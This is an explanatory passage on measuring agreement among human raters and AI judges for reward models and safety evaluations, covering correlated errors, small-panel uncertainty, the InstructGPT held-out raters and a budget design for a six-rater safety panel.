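If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, expanding a group from 3 to 30 adds the equivalent of little more than one independent rater. Errors could be correlated because raters attended the same training session, work for the same vendor, or share a language, education or political outlook. Recruiting from several sources helps more than recruiting more people from one. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a vendor's workforce and 0.1 between vendors. Thirty raters from one vendor are then equivalent to 3.1 independent raters, while six raters from six vendors are equivalent to 4.

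The best measurements of error correlation come from AI judges. Kohli had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. The majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

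*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product data and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were equivalent to about two by the same measure. When they instead measured how closely the panel's votes matched the spread of human opinion, it was equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people.

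Human raters may well be less alike than models trained on much of the same text, so these figures are a reason for caution about panels, not an estimate for people. Measuring *c* among people requires items with known answers, such as replies with planted faults. An analyst who correlates raters' labels instead of their errors must calculate the correlation separately for safe and unsafe replies. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes this point about repeated AI judgments. Two accurate raters will both call most unsafe replies unsafe, so their labels will be highly correlated in a mixed batch even if the raters never make the same mistake.

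### Two panels of three

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) shows how much results can vary between small panels. The researchers had AI customer-service agents handle the same task twice, with instructions to do better or worse on a quality such as friendliness. These instructions supplied a synthetic label for which transcript should be better. To check the labels, two panels of three people from the authors' company each judged a different 75 pairs of transcripts. Four of the six raters were interns.

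| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Both panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.350 |
| 95% interval | 0.29–0.60 | 0.09–0.38 | 0.24–0.45 |
| Cohen's kappa for each two raters | 0.32, 0.41, 0.63 | 0.12, 0.27, 0.34 | – |
| Unanimous pairs | 59% | 44% | 51% |

If the company had used only one panel, it would have reported an alpha of either 0.45 or 0.24. The difference has a 95% interval of about 0 to 0.42, so it could be due to chance, and the panels also judged different pairs. Some of the spread in kappa is also due to chance, because a kappa based on 75 pairs is uncertain by about 0.2 either way.

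Dropping one of three raters leaves a single pair, so the pairwise kappas are also leave-one-out estimates. For panel 1, they give a jackknife standard error of about 0.18. With only three raters, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of the usual two, so panel 1's interval would cover every value from 0 to 1. Three raters can show that instructions are failing or that a particular rater disagrees with the others, but not how well raters in general would agree.

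Chang and colleagues also replaced one human rater in each panel with the synthetic label. On all 150 pairs, average alpha went from 0.350 to 0.372, so the label agreed with people about as well as another person did. On the 104 pairs left after filtering, where two AI judges had both agreed with the synthetic label, alpha rose from 0.383 to 0.496. The researchers conclude that the synthetic label reflects the consensus more consistently than individual raters do. But the comparison on all 150 pairs is fairer, because a human rater would probably also have looked better if the researchers had kept only the pairs on which two AI judges agreed with that person.

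Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test of whether an AI model can replace human raters. They leave out each rater in turn and test whether the model matches the remaining raters as well as that person did, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. They ask for at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. With three raters, the model needs to win against only two, and the significance test for each rater treats the items, but not the raters, as a sample. A pass is therefore good evidence that the model could replace one of these raters, but weak evidence that it could replace anyone else.

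### What InstructGPT's held-out raters showed

The best-known attempt to test a reward model's raters against outsiders is from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project. The raters who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group came from the same vendors but hadn't taken the project's screening test and supplied no training data. Its members agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

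The 77.3% measures how often the new raters agreed with each other, so it does not prove that the training raters' preferences were widely shared. Two groups can each agree internally and still prefer different responses. For example, the training raters might all favour caution while the new raters all favour frankness. The figure may also be higher because the new raters, who judged none of the training data, had easier comparisons.

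Raters who had not supplied training data preferred InstructGPT to the GPT-3 models about as strongly as the training raters did. The researchers also split the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The reward models had therefore learned mostly preferences that the groups shared.

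All of these raters were contractors who had chosen this kind of work through the same vendors. The results support replacing one such contractor with another, but they don't show that nurses, teenagers or people who never do online piecework would prefer the same responses. Even within the project, raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

### More raters or more responses?

A project with a fixed budget can buy several ratings of each response or single ratings of more responses. Recent studies seem to disagree about which is better. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) argues for analysing all the ratings of each item instead of one combined score. According to Pandita and colleagues, it found that adding ratings per item often matters more than adding items for models that output numerical scores. They also cite a study in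 which 1,000 ratings were enough if each item had more than ten. Li and colleagues, however, cite work by Dorner and Hardt showing that, under certain assumptions about binary comparisons, a large enough budget can be better spent on new items.

Pandita and colleagues' simulations show that how many raters each item needs depends on the measure. In DICES, 1,000 ratings, with 100 people per conversation, were enough to compare models by how closely they matched the spread of human opinion. One rating per comment worked best when they compared models by how often they matched the majority label in the toxicity data.

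A thousand ratings at 100 per conversation cover only ten conversations. That was enough in the simulation because the weaker model's errors fell at random across all conversations. A real assistant might fail only when a user mentions self-harm, and a sample of ten could easily contain no such conversation. For safety work, this is a strong reason not to use all the ratings on a few conversations.

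The number of different people matters separately from the number of ratings per response. Suppose a project wants an assistant's average safety score. If *R* raters share the work equally and give *n* ratings to *N* replies, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{n}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is one point for reply quality, half a point for rater severity, and one point for the remaining error. With 600 ratings, the standard errors are as follows.

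| Use of 600 ratings | 6 raters | 30 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 600 replies, one rating each | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 200 replies, three ratings each | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Spreading the same work over 30 raters instead of six nearly halves the error, while tripling the number of replies hardly changes it. To estimate an overall average, a project should use many raters and many replies, with few ratings of each reply. To find out which replies people disagree about, the project needs many ratings of each reply.

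Pairwise comparisons of models have the same limit. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) estimates that detecting a 56% preference for one model takes about 731 judgments, excluding ties, and warns that dependence between judgments makes detection harder. Suppose ten raters give 73 judgments each, and two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05 because some raters like one model's style. Their 730 judgments would then provide about as much information as 160 independent ones, and more judgments from the same ten raters could never raise that figure above 200.

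### A design for a small safety panel

Suppose a developer can afford six regular raters and about 2,800 judgments of whether replies are safe. The budget could be divided like this:

| Part | Replies | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| All six raters judge a core set | 60 | 360 |
| Each rater judges 40 core replies again, weeks later | 40 | 240 |
| Two raters judge each new reply, in rotating pairs | 900 | 1,800 |
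| Six outsiders judge the core set | the same 60 | 360 |

All six raters label the core set, which gives 15 pairs of raters to compare and allows a leave-one-out test. The set should include many replies that are likely to be unsafe, and about 20 of its replies should contain planted faults, such as a wrong dose. If each rater independently missed a fault 20% of the time, all six would miss the same one about once in 15,600 faults. If all six miss even one of the 20, they almost certainly share a blind spot.

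The repeats serve as anchor items for checking drift. Forty per rater is enough to notice a large change in one person's standards but not a small one. Rotating the pairs gives every two raters another 60 replies in common, which helps distinguish a strict rater from a bad batch of replies. It also prevents two people from developing conventions that nobody else shares.

The outsiders should come from a different vendor and get only the written instructions. The most useful result is how their agreement with the regular raters compares with the regular raters' agreement among themselves. If alpha is 0.4 between the two groups but 0.6 among the regular raters, the regular raters probably share an understanding that isn't in the instructions. This comparison is rough with 60 replies and 12 people, but it directly tests what resampling the six regular raters can only estimate.

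The developer should report how many people took part, how it recruited and trained them, and how many judged each reply. It should give alpha for single ratings with two intervals, one from resampling replies and one from resampling raters, along with the agreement for each pair of raters. If it trains on averages, it should also report their reliability and the number of ratings in each. For any main conclusion, such as that a new assistant is safer than the old one, it should give each rater's result separately. It should release every judgment with its date and an anonymous rater ID, because others can't resample the raters without the IDs. Pandita and colleagues found few datasets with enough ratings and persistent IDs for this kind of analysis.
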